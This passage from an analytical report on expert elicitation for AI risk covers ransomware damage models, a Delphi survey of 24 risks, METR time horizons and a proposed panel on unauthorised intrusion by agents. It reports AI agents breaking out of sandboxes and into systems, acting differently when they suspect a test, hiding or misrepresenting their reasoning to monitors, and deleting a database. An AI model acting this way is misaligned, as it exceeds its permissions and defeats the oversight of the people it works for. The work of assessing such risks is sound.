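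This disagreement is about what contest puzzles measure, so more puzzles would not settle it. Murray and colleagues recommend more direct evidence, such as trials that compare people working with and without AI. The virology trial with novices, in which AI helped much less than forecasters had expected, somewhat supports Group B's reasoning, though it was in a different field.

Other effects may have shaped the estimates. One expert in Group B lowered an estimate for the easiest task from 75 per cent to 30 after the discussion, either because it cleared up a mistake or because the expert anchored on the baseline and the other answers. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task, since the tasks came in order of difficulty. Experts also asked what defences the company had, how long the gang had to succeed, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only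 once. The organisers noticed that experts were making different assumptions about such points, so part of the disagreement may come from answering slightly different questions.

By the end of 2025 the best score on Cybench was 82 per cent, so a model close to the strongest one the panel had to imagine now exists. The panel's estimate for such a model therefore applies to present-day criminals, but it would still be hard to check because gangs do not publish their failures.

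### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

The pilot covered one step of one attack. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray and colleagues extend the idea to every step from attacker to damage. They object that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the harm it might cause. American aviation rules, by contrast, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Numerical predictions are also useful because events can contradict them. If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply damages by ten and they stay flat, the model needs to be revised.

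Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. These experts worked on a single scenario, in which organised gangs break into small companies, steal their data, lock their computers and demand a ransom. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range, a level of confidence and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. They did this twice, with an online discussion in between. Language models prompted to act as experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

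The calculation starts with a world in which AI gives the gangs no real help:

10 gangs × 200 attacks each a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Each number comes from published reports on ransomware, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed it. The damage per attack, for example, is $650,000 for recovery plus an average ransom of $165,000, which assumes that 30 per cent of victims pay $550,000 each.

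AI affects the risk estimate through the individual factors. The estimated number of gangs depends on how well a model does on BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The reasoning is that a model that can exploit such flaws makes the early steps of an attack easier, which should draw in more gangs. In autumn 2025 the best system solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks. The paper tabulates answers from simulated experts. For a model at about that level, their most likely number of gangs was 12, with a 90 per cent range of 4 to 58. For a model that could solve the whole benchmark, it was 18.

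If nothing else changed, 12 gangs would cause about $122 million in damage a year, 18 would cause about $180 million, and 58 would cause about $590 million. The full model also varies the other factors. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. Taking all the factors from one expert at a time preserves the link between them, since an expert who expects many gangs may also expect many attacks. All experts have equal weight, and there are no seed questions.

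With the AI of autumn 2025, the simulated experts' most likely figure for total damage was $103 million a year, with a 90 per cent range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. That figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, while the $102 million without AI is a product of best estimates, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. If the damage followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the same range, its mean would be about $450 million.

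Murray and colleagues measure AI's effect by comparing the means of the distributions with and without AI. By this measure, the AI of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to lower it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers suspect the apparent decrease was partly a side effect of the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Cutting off the high values lowers a mean even if the most likely value stays the same.

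For the one scenario that both kinds of expert estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. The mean of their distribution lay above its 75th percentile, so a small share of very high values accounted for much of the total, as Expert 5's estimates did in the Livermore study. The human experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of gangs, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even careful experts can lose track in a task this large. One estimated that a factor with AI would be only a third of its baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

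Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are also weak. No benchmark measured how well an AI model negotiates a ransom, so the organisers used Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well a gang can lock a victim's files. The risk models leave out any response by defenders. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

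The baseline is easier to defend because it can be checked against past ransomware payments. It implies that the ten gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling that up to everyone thought to be in the business gives about $600 million a year, and the analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million worldwide in 2024. A tenfold error in the baseline would probably have shown up in this comparison.

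### 272 experts and 24 risks

The largest of these studies was much broader but less detailed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. It used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy or privacy. The experts did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they make pragmatic, cost-effective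 efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome, with 95 per cent confidence intervals where the paper's main text states them:

| Risk | Current practices continue | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
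| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

If current practices continue, the experts' average estimate is at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, it is still at least 5 per cent for all 24.

The intervals in the table understate how much the experts disagreed. They show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, so they narrow as more people answer, however much those people disagree. A 95 per cent interval is roughly 3.9 × s / √n wide, where s is the standard deviation of the individual answers and n the number of raters. For dangerous capabilities, the interval is 9.5 points wide and 120 experts claimed the relevant expertise, so s is about 27 points, which is more than the average itself. Since nobody can give a probability below zero, many experts must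 have given low figures and a few very high ones. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

They also warn that the figures summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. News coverage left out some of this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that could cost millions of lives. But an expert could assign points to the catastrophic level for a financial loss with no deaths, and the one-in-five figure is an average of widely differing opinions.

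Nobody can combine the 24 figures into an overall probability either, because the risks overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent, but only if the risks were independent.

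The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general, because some members had nominated themselves and each rated the risks they had chosen to work on. Forecasting tournaments have given probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for catastrophe by 2030, but they defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case as 800 million deaths. The study included no questions with known answers, so we can't tell from it which group is better calibrated.

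MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, states that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That is a good reason to act on the largest risks, even if the experts' estimates are wrong by a factor of several. But the average is so close to 10 per cent that the threshold is not much use for telling risks apart. Saeri and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of the harm scale could move individual risks across it.

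### What the panels left out

In both cyber studies, the experts had to assume that criminals have full access to the model's abilities. This leaves out the model's tendency to refuse, which is one of its dispositions, along with any other safeguards. The effect can be large. In the fourth row of the Cybench table, access to the model raises the gang's chance of success from 25 to 48 per cent. If the gang could get the model to cooperate only 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise worked without it, the chance would be

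0.3 × 48% + 0.7 × 25% = 32%

so the model would add seven points instead of 23. Murray and colleagues say that their method could include a factor for access. They left it out because people could still get round the safeguards of even the most advanced models.

Of these panels, Saeri and colleagues' came closest to asking about a system's own behaviour, with an item on AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. In all, 125 experts said they knew about this risk, but their comments show that they had different events in mind. One doubted that existing tools could form goals of their own. Another expected many narrow systems to cause smaller kinds of damage. A third included the case of a coding assistant that deletes a company's database while carrying out a task.

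The item also combines the chance that a system has a dangerous disposition with the chance that the disposition leads to catastrophe. One expert could answer 17 per cent because they think such dispositions are certain to appear and have a 17 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. Another could give the same answer because they think the dispositions have only a 20 per cent chance of appearing but an 85 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if they do. The first expert would want better containment, and the second would want to know whether a particular system has the disposition.

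None of these panels estimated how often a given system would deceive its developers, hide an aim or act outside its instructions. Murray and colleagues intended their method to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but had tested it only on cyberattacks. The virology panel also asked about deaths from a human-caused epidemic. The focus on harm caused by people is understandable, because human attackers' motives are familiar and records of past attacks can provide a baseline.

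A method that multiplies a baseline does not work when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If nobody does this today, the experts have no baseline to multiply and must estimate an absolute figure without one. Until recently, there was also no baseline for AI systems that break into computers on their own initiative. The incidents of 2026 have provided a few observations, such as the nine runs out of 43 in AISI's exercise, though they come from unusual conditions.

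### A rating in words

AI companies assess how their systems will behave, but they publish the results in words rather than numbers. Pogorelec reports that in November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. OpenAI also uses words, such as "medium" and "high" for biological risk, though these ratings concern what a model can do rather than how it will behave. Murray and colleagues complain that such scorecards do not translate a model's abilities into estimates of real harm.

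Anthropic had much richer evidence for its rating, including the sandbox tests and the audit of the model's internal states, than any of the panels had. The cybersecurity experts in the pilot, for example, had a few minutes with the description of a puzzle. But Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.2's behaviour in real use is harder to predict because its outputs contain suspicions that it is being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models.

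A reader cannot recover a probability from the word "low". Suppose three experts estimate the chance that an AI model causes a serious incident within a year. One says 1 in 10,000, another 1 in 1,000 and the third 1 in 20. All three might call the risk "low". Their median is 1 in 1,000 and their mean is 1.7 per cent, so a regulator who tolerated a risk of 1 in 500 would approve the release on the median and refuse it on the mean. A reader told only that the risk is "low" would not know that the estimates differ by a factor of 500, or that the decision depends mostly on whether the third expert has a good reason for the higher estimate.

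A structured panel would have to define the incident and the period it covers, and publish each expert's range and reasons. It could show, for example, how much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the model behaves well only in response to signs that it is being tested. If the panel included people from outside the company, readers could also see whether insiders and outsiders draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

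Numbers would also make changes between models easier to interpret. When Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" with Mythos 5.1, readers could not tell whether the estimate had doubled or grown a hundredfold. A panel that had given a probability before the cyber-test incidents of 2026 could have compared it with what happened. If the probability had been far too low, the experts would have had a reason to widen their ranges for the next model.

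## Time and cost against the pace of AI releases

A four-month panel that began studying Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 would have reported in November, the month Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. The rate of violations in the sandbox test was 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. An estimate that was sound when the experts gave it could therefore have been wrong by a factor of 13 by the time someone used it.

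The NRC ranks the cost and duration of SSHAC studies only in words, based on experience:

| Level | Evaluators | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two | Shortest | Lowest |
| 2 | A small team, or one for each half | Slightly longer than Level 1 | Somewhat above Level 1 |
| 3 | Ten or more in two teams | Significantly longer than Level 2 | Significantly above Level 2 |
| 4 | 10 to 20 experts, or 8 to 12 small teams | Like Level 3 or longer | Somewhat above Level 3 |

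According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), an ordinary Delphi study with three rounds takes three to four months, and its experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour, six experts cost $72,000 for a five-day week. If the ten evaluators of a Level 3 study each spent 40 working days on it, their time would cost $960,000 at that rate, not counting reviewers, travel or calculations.

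### What doubles every 3.6 months

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks.

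If the horizon is H₀ when a study starts, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/3.6)

For a one-year study the factor is 2^3.33, or about ten. The same formula applied to some of the studies in earlier sections gives:

| Study | Experts | Time taken | Growth of the horizon over that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASOS, Level 4 | 21 | About four years | 10,000-fold |
| Delphi study of 24 AI risks | 272 | Up to three months | 1.8-fold |
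| WIPP waste-particle panel, 1997 | 6 | 39 days from the EPA's order to the final report, with five days of meetings | 1.3-fold |
| One monthly survey of the LEAP panel | 339 | One month | 1.2-fold |
| Pilot on AI-assisted malware | 9 | Two hours, not counting preparation | None |

The first row is arithmetic, not a forecast, since nobody knows whether the trend will last four years.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can check. The task times come from contractors who know no more about the project than a new employee would, so an insider might finish a two-hour task much faster. Success "half the time" is an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always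 failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of 10 per cent in the 3.6-month doubling time would put a year's growth anywhere from eightfold to thirteenfold. The choice of period affects the estimated growth rate more. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 197 days for the whole record and 131 days since 2023, or growth of 3.6-fold and sevenfold a year.

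AI's performance on real work may lag far behind extrapolations of METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

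A time horizon measures ability rather than disposition, but it matters to a panel on behaviour because longer tasks give a system more chances to misbehave. Suppose a system breaks a rule on average once in 1,000 hours of work. The chance of at least one violation during a 27-hour task is 1 − exp(−0.027), or 2.7 per cent. During a task ten times as long, it is 24 per cent. If a panel took a year to estimate the first figure, users would have stopped setting tasks of that length by the time it finished.

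### Running a smaller study

A developer in a hurry could commission a Level 2 study instead of a Level 3, but the evaluators would then not see proponents of rival accounts question one another. This is a serious loss when the subject is AI behaviour, because much of the estimated risk can come from a branch that few experts favour, and the weight of that branch depends on how well their case stands up to objections.

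Some of the saved time may also be lost to a slower review by the regulator. The NRC warns against saving time by bringing in reviewers only at the end, because a late objection can force the team to repeat almost the whole study.

A better way to save time is to ask the panel fewer questions. The 1997 panel on waste particles finished so quickly because the EPA had left it only one. An AI developer could likewise ask its panel only about the one or two numbers that dominate the estimated risk. However, somebody first has to build a tree to find those numbers, and a quick panel on a narrow question is unlikely to notice if the tree is missing a branch.

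### Estimates made in advance

Experts can also do the slow part before the model exists. They estimate the risk at each of several levels of capability, and when a new model arrives, testers only need to find its level:

P(harm) = Σ P(harm | c) P(c)

The experts supply P(harm | c), the probability of harm given capability level c, in advance, and the testers supply P(c) once they have the model.

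Murray and colleagues' malware pilot took this form. Its experts put the criminal gang's chance of success at 35 per cent if the model could solve the 123-minute hacking task and 48 per cent if it could solve the 244-minute one. Suppose testers are sure that a new model can do the first and think it has an even chance of doing the second. The estimate is then 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 48%, or about 42 per cent, without reconvening the experts. Testing can still be slow, as METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, partly because people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

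This approach fails when models outgrow the scale, as they nearly did with the pilot's benchmark within the year. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it has since added much longer ones. If a model passes the top of the scale, the organisers have to consult the experts again, which will happen often for the most capable models.

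A model's level of capability is also a poor predictor of its conduct. Mythos 5.2's greater ability would not have led a panel to expect a thirteenfold fall in sandbox violations. Experts could add more conditions, but each one multiplies the number of estimates. Combining five levels of capability, three training methods, three kinds of deployment, and whether or not the model suspects a test gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 estimates. The ransomware experts were asked for only 50 each, and some still lost track.

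Experts also do not always stand by such estimates. Biosecurity experts had forecast a fivefold rise in epidemic risk, but a later panel's answers did not show it.

### Panels that keep meeting

A standing panel can revise its estimates as events unfold. Scientists have done this on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where the Soufrière Hills Volcano began erupting in 1995. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes consistent numerical assessments of the danger from 1997 to 2014. According to Discover MNI's *Increased Volcanic Activity Unlikely in the Coming Year, Says Scientific Advisory Committee* (2022), the committee that makes these assessments spent a week in meetings for its 27th assessment and expected no increase in activity over the following year. Twenty-seven assessments is an average of at least one a year since 1997.

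The committee asks questions whose answers will become known from what the volcano does. *Expert Elicitation Case Histories* (Aspinall, 2013) gives an example in which the experts estimated the chance that the next significant development, within a year, would be a fresh flow of lava. Their median was 34.1 per cent, with a range of 6.3 to 66.1.

Aspinall scored such forecasts with the Brier skill score:

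BSS = 1 − (p − o)² / (q − o)²

where p is the panel's probability, q is the probability from some simple reference, such as the past frequency of the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 1, and any positive score beats the reference. Suppose the reference for the lava question was 20 per cent. If lava had flowed, the panel would have scored 1 − 0.434/0.64 = 0.32. If it had not, the score would have been 1 − 0.116/0.04 = −1.9.

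Of 110 forecasts, 84 had a positive score, including 61 of the 75 on which lives depended. This is a good record, and few panels have one as long. But Aspinall notes that the 14 failures in the life-critical group included some important life-threatening scenarios, and counting positive scores treats a narrow miss the same as a disastrous one.

Other panels have met more often. *Responding to eruptive transitions during the 2020–2021 eruption of La Soufrière volcano* describes how scientists on St Vincent regularly elicited probabilities to advise the emergency services and to judge whether colleagues could safely work near the vent. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes 40 interviews with 15 experts during an epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each month, eight to ten of the experts estimated the chances that reported cases in each health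 zone would exceed 2, 6 and 20. They identified the zone at highest risk in December, but their accuracy varied by month and zone.

A panel on AI would have to meet every 3.6 × log₂ 1.5, or 2.1, months to keep its evidence from lagging the newest models by more than a factor of 1.5 in time horizon. Ten experts meeting for a week six times a year would spend 300 working days, which would cost $720,000 at the earlier rate. The LEAP panel forecasts monthly by surveying its members, which is cheaper but gives them less room to question one another.

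The Montserrat scientists also had the advantage of studying the same volcano every year, so what they learned from a wrong forecast in 2003 still applied in 2010. More funding would not give an AI panel this advantage, because the panel has a new model to study with every release. Its members can learn how much to trust their own ranges, but they may learn little about a new model from an error about the previous one.

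### Language models as the experts

Lorenz and Fritz avoid the wait for experts by using language models instead. They give one model five personas, each with a different kind of expertise. Each persona reads the same evidence and returns an estimate, a range and written reasons. Another instance of the model acts as mediator and summarises the answers and main arguments anonymously. The personas then revise their estimates, and the software combines them.

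Nobody knows the true value of the quantities that matter, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on quantities that can be checked. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid the score of one AI agent (a model equipped with tools), and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting an average of the other scores.

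The ranges were much worse than the estimates. They contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A panel faces this situation with each new frontier model.

Another reason for caution is that the panels relied on what they already knew about each agent. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation on two of the benchmarks fell from above 0.9 to −0.22 and −0.40. Restoring the agents' names accounted for nearly all the recovery. Panels have no such prior knowledge of a model that its developer has only just trained.

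Lorenz and Fritz also used artificial panels to repeat three human elicitations, on malware, ransomware and the ice sheets. The artificial panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities and diverged most on distant dates and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain. In the ransomware study, they traced one consistent gap to a question that could be read in two ways, and the estimates agreed after they reworded it. This suggests that organisers could run an artificial panel the week before the human one to find ambiguous questions, without having to trust its answers.

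Five personas are not five experts, because they share one model and so many of its errors. If the errors of n panellists have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.8, five personas are worth 1.2 opinions and a hundred are worth 1.25. Mixing models from several developers would lower the correlation, though these models learn from much of the same text.

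The benchmarks measured what agents can do, but asking a model how a similar model will behave raises a further difficulty. Suppose a panel of models is asked how much weight the concealed-aims branch deserves. Models without concealed aims would probably give it a low weight, and models with concealed aims would have a reason to do the same. If both would give the same answer, that answer is not evidence about whether the panel has concealed aims. A good score on seed questions does not help, since a model with concealed aims could answer those honestly.

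A model's account of its own actions can mislead even when the model is hiding nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's answers about an attack often did not match what it did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. This weakness matters for evaluation more generally, because most of an evaluator expert's work is weighing arguments that no computer can check. For now, artificial panels seem best suited to questions about capability, with people judging conduct.

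### When to reopen a study

All four shortcuts leave a developer with an existing study and a newer model. The NRC has rules for a similar problem, since a hazard study reflects only what was known when the experts finished. A small team first does a Level 1 study with the new information and compares it with the old study. The team checks whether the data and models have changed, whether this alters the inputs, and whether the mean hazard has moved. It also asks whether the old study's technical reasoning still holds even if the hazard is the same, whether the new hazard exceeds what engineers designed the plant for, and whether the resulting risk exceeds the regulator's goals.

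The comparison leads to one of five outcomes. The last column is a draft of what could trigger each for a study of an AI system's behaviour:

| Outcome | The NRC's rule for hazard studies | Possible trigger for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Many inputs have changed, or the changes matter greatly; start again at Level 3 or 4 | A new training method, or misbehaviour of a kind that no branch allowed for |
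| Revise | A few inputs have changed; redo those at Level 2 or 3 | A new result that bears on one node, such as a better measurement of how often the model recognises tests |
| Refine | Adapt a regional study to one site at Level 2 or 3 | The same underlying model in a new product, with different tools or safeguards |
| Correct | Fix a non-technical error, with no SSHAC process | A misprinted figure |
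| No update | The old study still represents the defensible interpretations | A new version with the same kind of training, whose test results fall within the published ranges |

The fourth point of comparison is especially important for AI. Two models may break out of a sandbox equally rarely, one because of its training and the other because it recognises the test. The change in explanation is then a reason to reopen the study, even though the measured rate is the same.

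Refining an existing study could save the most time. For AI, the equivalent of a regional study would be a thorough study of how a family of training methods shapes conduct. A Level 2 study would then refine it for each model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, would need one broad study and two refinements. This would not work if developers changed their training methods as often as they released models, because the broad study would no longer apply.

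The NRC sets no numerical threshold for a significant change and leaves the decision to the team's judgement. AI developers would do better to fix a threshold in advance, because they have a commercial interest in deciding that nothing has changed. The 20 per cent threshold Renault suggested for seismic hazard would be too sensitive for AI. In the earlier tree of training theories, shifting 0.05 of the weight raised the mean by a factor of 1.7, and two careful experts could easily differ by 0.05 in the weights they assign. A more reasonable trigger would be a change in the mean by a factor of three, or any test result outside the panel's published 90 per cent range.

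Outsiders can check the second of these triggers if the developer publishes its test results, but they usually cannot tell whether a training method is new, because developers rarely describe their methods in enough detail. A rule that calls for a replacement study after a change in training method would therefore depend on the developer to report the change, or on a regulator with the right to ask about it.

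## What a panel on untested AI behaviour would need

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that can work on software projects for hours without supervision. The agent will have internet access, and the company worries that it might break into other people's computers to finish a task, as several models did during security tests in 2026.

### A question that events can answer

"Will the agent be safe?" has no observable answer. A usable question names an act, a system, a setting and a period:

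| Part | Wording for the panel | What the wording prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Logs in to, or changes, a computer system that the user has not authorised the agent to use | Some experts counting harmless visits to public websites |
| System | The version the company plans to release, with its standard safeguards on | Experts imagining different safeguards |
| Setting | Customers' tasks in which the agent has internet access and works for at least an hour without anyone approving its actions | Short, supervised tasks diluting the rate |
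| Period | The first 90 days after release | Arguments about when to start counting |

The experts estimate how many such acts will occur per million tasks. Automatic monitors miss violations, so people should also read a random sample of the agent's work to count them. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 tasks has an 82 per cent chance of containing no break-in, so the panel should also estimate the rate of a milder and more common act, such as using a password that the user did not provide. If that happens once in 1,000 tasks, the sample should contain about 20 cases, enough to show within three months whether the experts' ranges were reasonable. As with small earthquakes, accurate estimates for the milder act would be only weak evidence that the experts are right about the serious one.

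The experts also need to know what decision their answer will inform. Suppose customers will run 2 million such tasks in the 90 days, and the company's board will tolerate at most 10 expected break-ins. The evaluators give a 70 per cent probability that the rate is 1 in a million, 25 per cent that it is 1 in 100,000, and 5 per cent that it is 1 in 1,000. The mean is 53 break-ins per million tasks, or 106 over the period, so the company should not release the agent with unrestricted access. If people had to approve every connection to a new outside system and caught 95 per cent of the improper ones, the expected number would fall to about five, and the company could release the agent.

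The board is responsible for the limit of 10, because AI experts have no special knowledge of how many break-ins a company or the public should accept.

### The people and their evidence

A panel on one question could have nine evaluators. Some would be machine learning researchers, but others should know about related problems, such as computer intrusions or fraud by employees who know that auditors are watching. At most three should have ties to an AI developer, matching the one-third limit that the EPA set at WIPP. The evaluators would answer seed questions before seeing any evidence about the agent. After discussing the evidence, each would give a separate distribution, as at SSHAC Level 4, so that readers can see how much they still disagree.

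The organisers would invite a proponent for each rival account of what training instils, from a broad character to concealed aims. They should also invite someone to argue for a possibility that nobody has put on the logic tree, since the missing branch at Fukushima mattered more than any of the weights. The developer's staff could be proponents, since they know the agent best and would not have to pretend to be neutral in that role.

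The evaluators should see the raw transcripts of tests, including failed tests, and a record of each time the developer retrained the agent after a failure. They also need a description of the training, reports of past incidents, and the findings of any tools that read the agent's internal states. They should pick some transcripts at random themselves, because a developer can mislead a panel by selecting accurate but unrepresentative examples, and they should be able to run small tests of their own. Before the panel meets, the developer would have to run every experiment required by a rule like the EPA's on obtainable data.

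Three reviewers would follow the work from the planning stage. An outside body such as AISI should choose them, so that the developer has no say in who reviews the study. Their closing letter should list everything the developer declined to show the panel.

Three weeks of work by each of the nine evaluators would cost $324,000 at $300 an hour. The panel would have only one question to answer, so it could aim to finish as quickly as the WIPP panel on waste particles.

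### Evidence inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI can already observe more advanced models than any outside panel can. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, is based on the views of more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two firms. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models are difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release them. Some think researchers will find a solution, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

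A panel that sees only published results would therefore be judging an older generation of systems. Its evidence, including model transcripts, may also become less informative as models improve. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them.

A panel would still be needed if companies kept their strongest models for internal use, an option the sources said was under debate. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI. For an internal model, the panel would need to consider behaviour on the company's own computers from the time staff begin using the model, months before any release. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow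 its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

People who pass evidence to outsiders may be taking a personal risk. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently, and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation. OpenAI and the three disagree about the reasons for the dismissals.

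OpenAI said an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct by all three. The company did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face case.

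The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak reports being told, only verbally, that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was the job. Wang reports that the stated reason was access to an executive's email. Wang says OpenAI had granted this access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when asked. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter of 8 October, they wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors much less access.

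Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company with valuable and dangerous technology needs rules about what its staff share. But an employee who has followed the dispute might well hesitate to answer an evaluator's question frankly.

A panel could reduce this risk by making a written agreement with the company before work starts. The agreement would name the employees who may speak to the panel, list the subjects they may discuss, and give the company a short deadline, perhaps two working days, to object to a disclosure. After the deadline, the company could not discipline anyone for an answer within the agreed limits. The evaluators would treat each objection as missing evidence and widen their uncertainty ranges if that evidence mattered.

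### Auditors and the European code

On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that will open them to more outside scrutiny. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of control. Companies run internal controls on their models, a separate internal team checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers. The internal controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways, which is the behaviour the panel is asked about.

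In December the companies agreed to dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that they would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

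None of the dated commitments requires anyone to estimate how a model will behave in untested conditions. An auditor can check that the alarm for unauthorised access works without knowing how often the model will set it off. But the accord does provide two things a panel would need: an outside auditor with access, who could commission the panel, and a board committee that could set the limit and receive the result.

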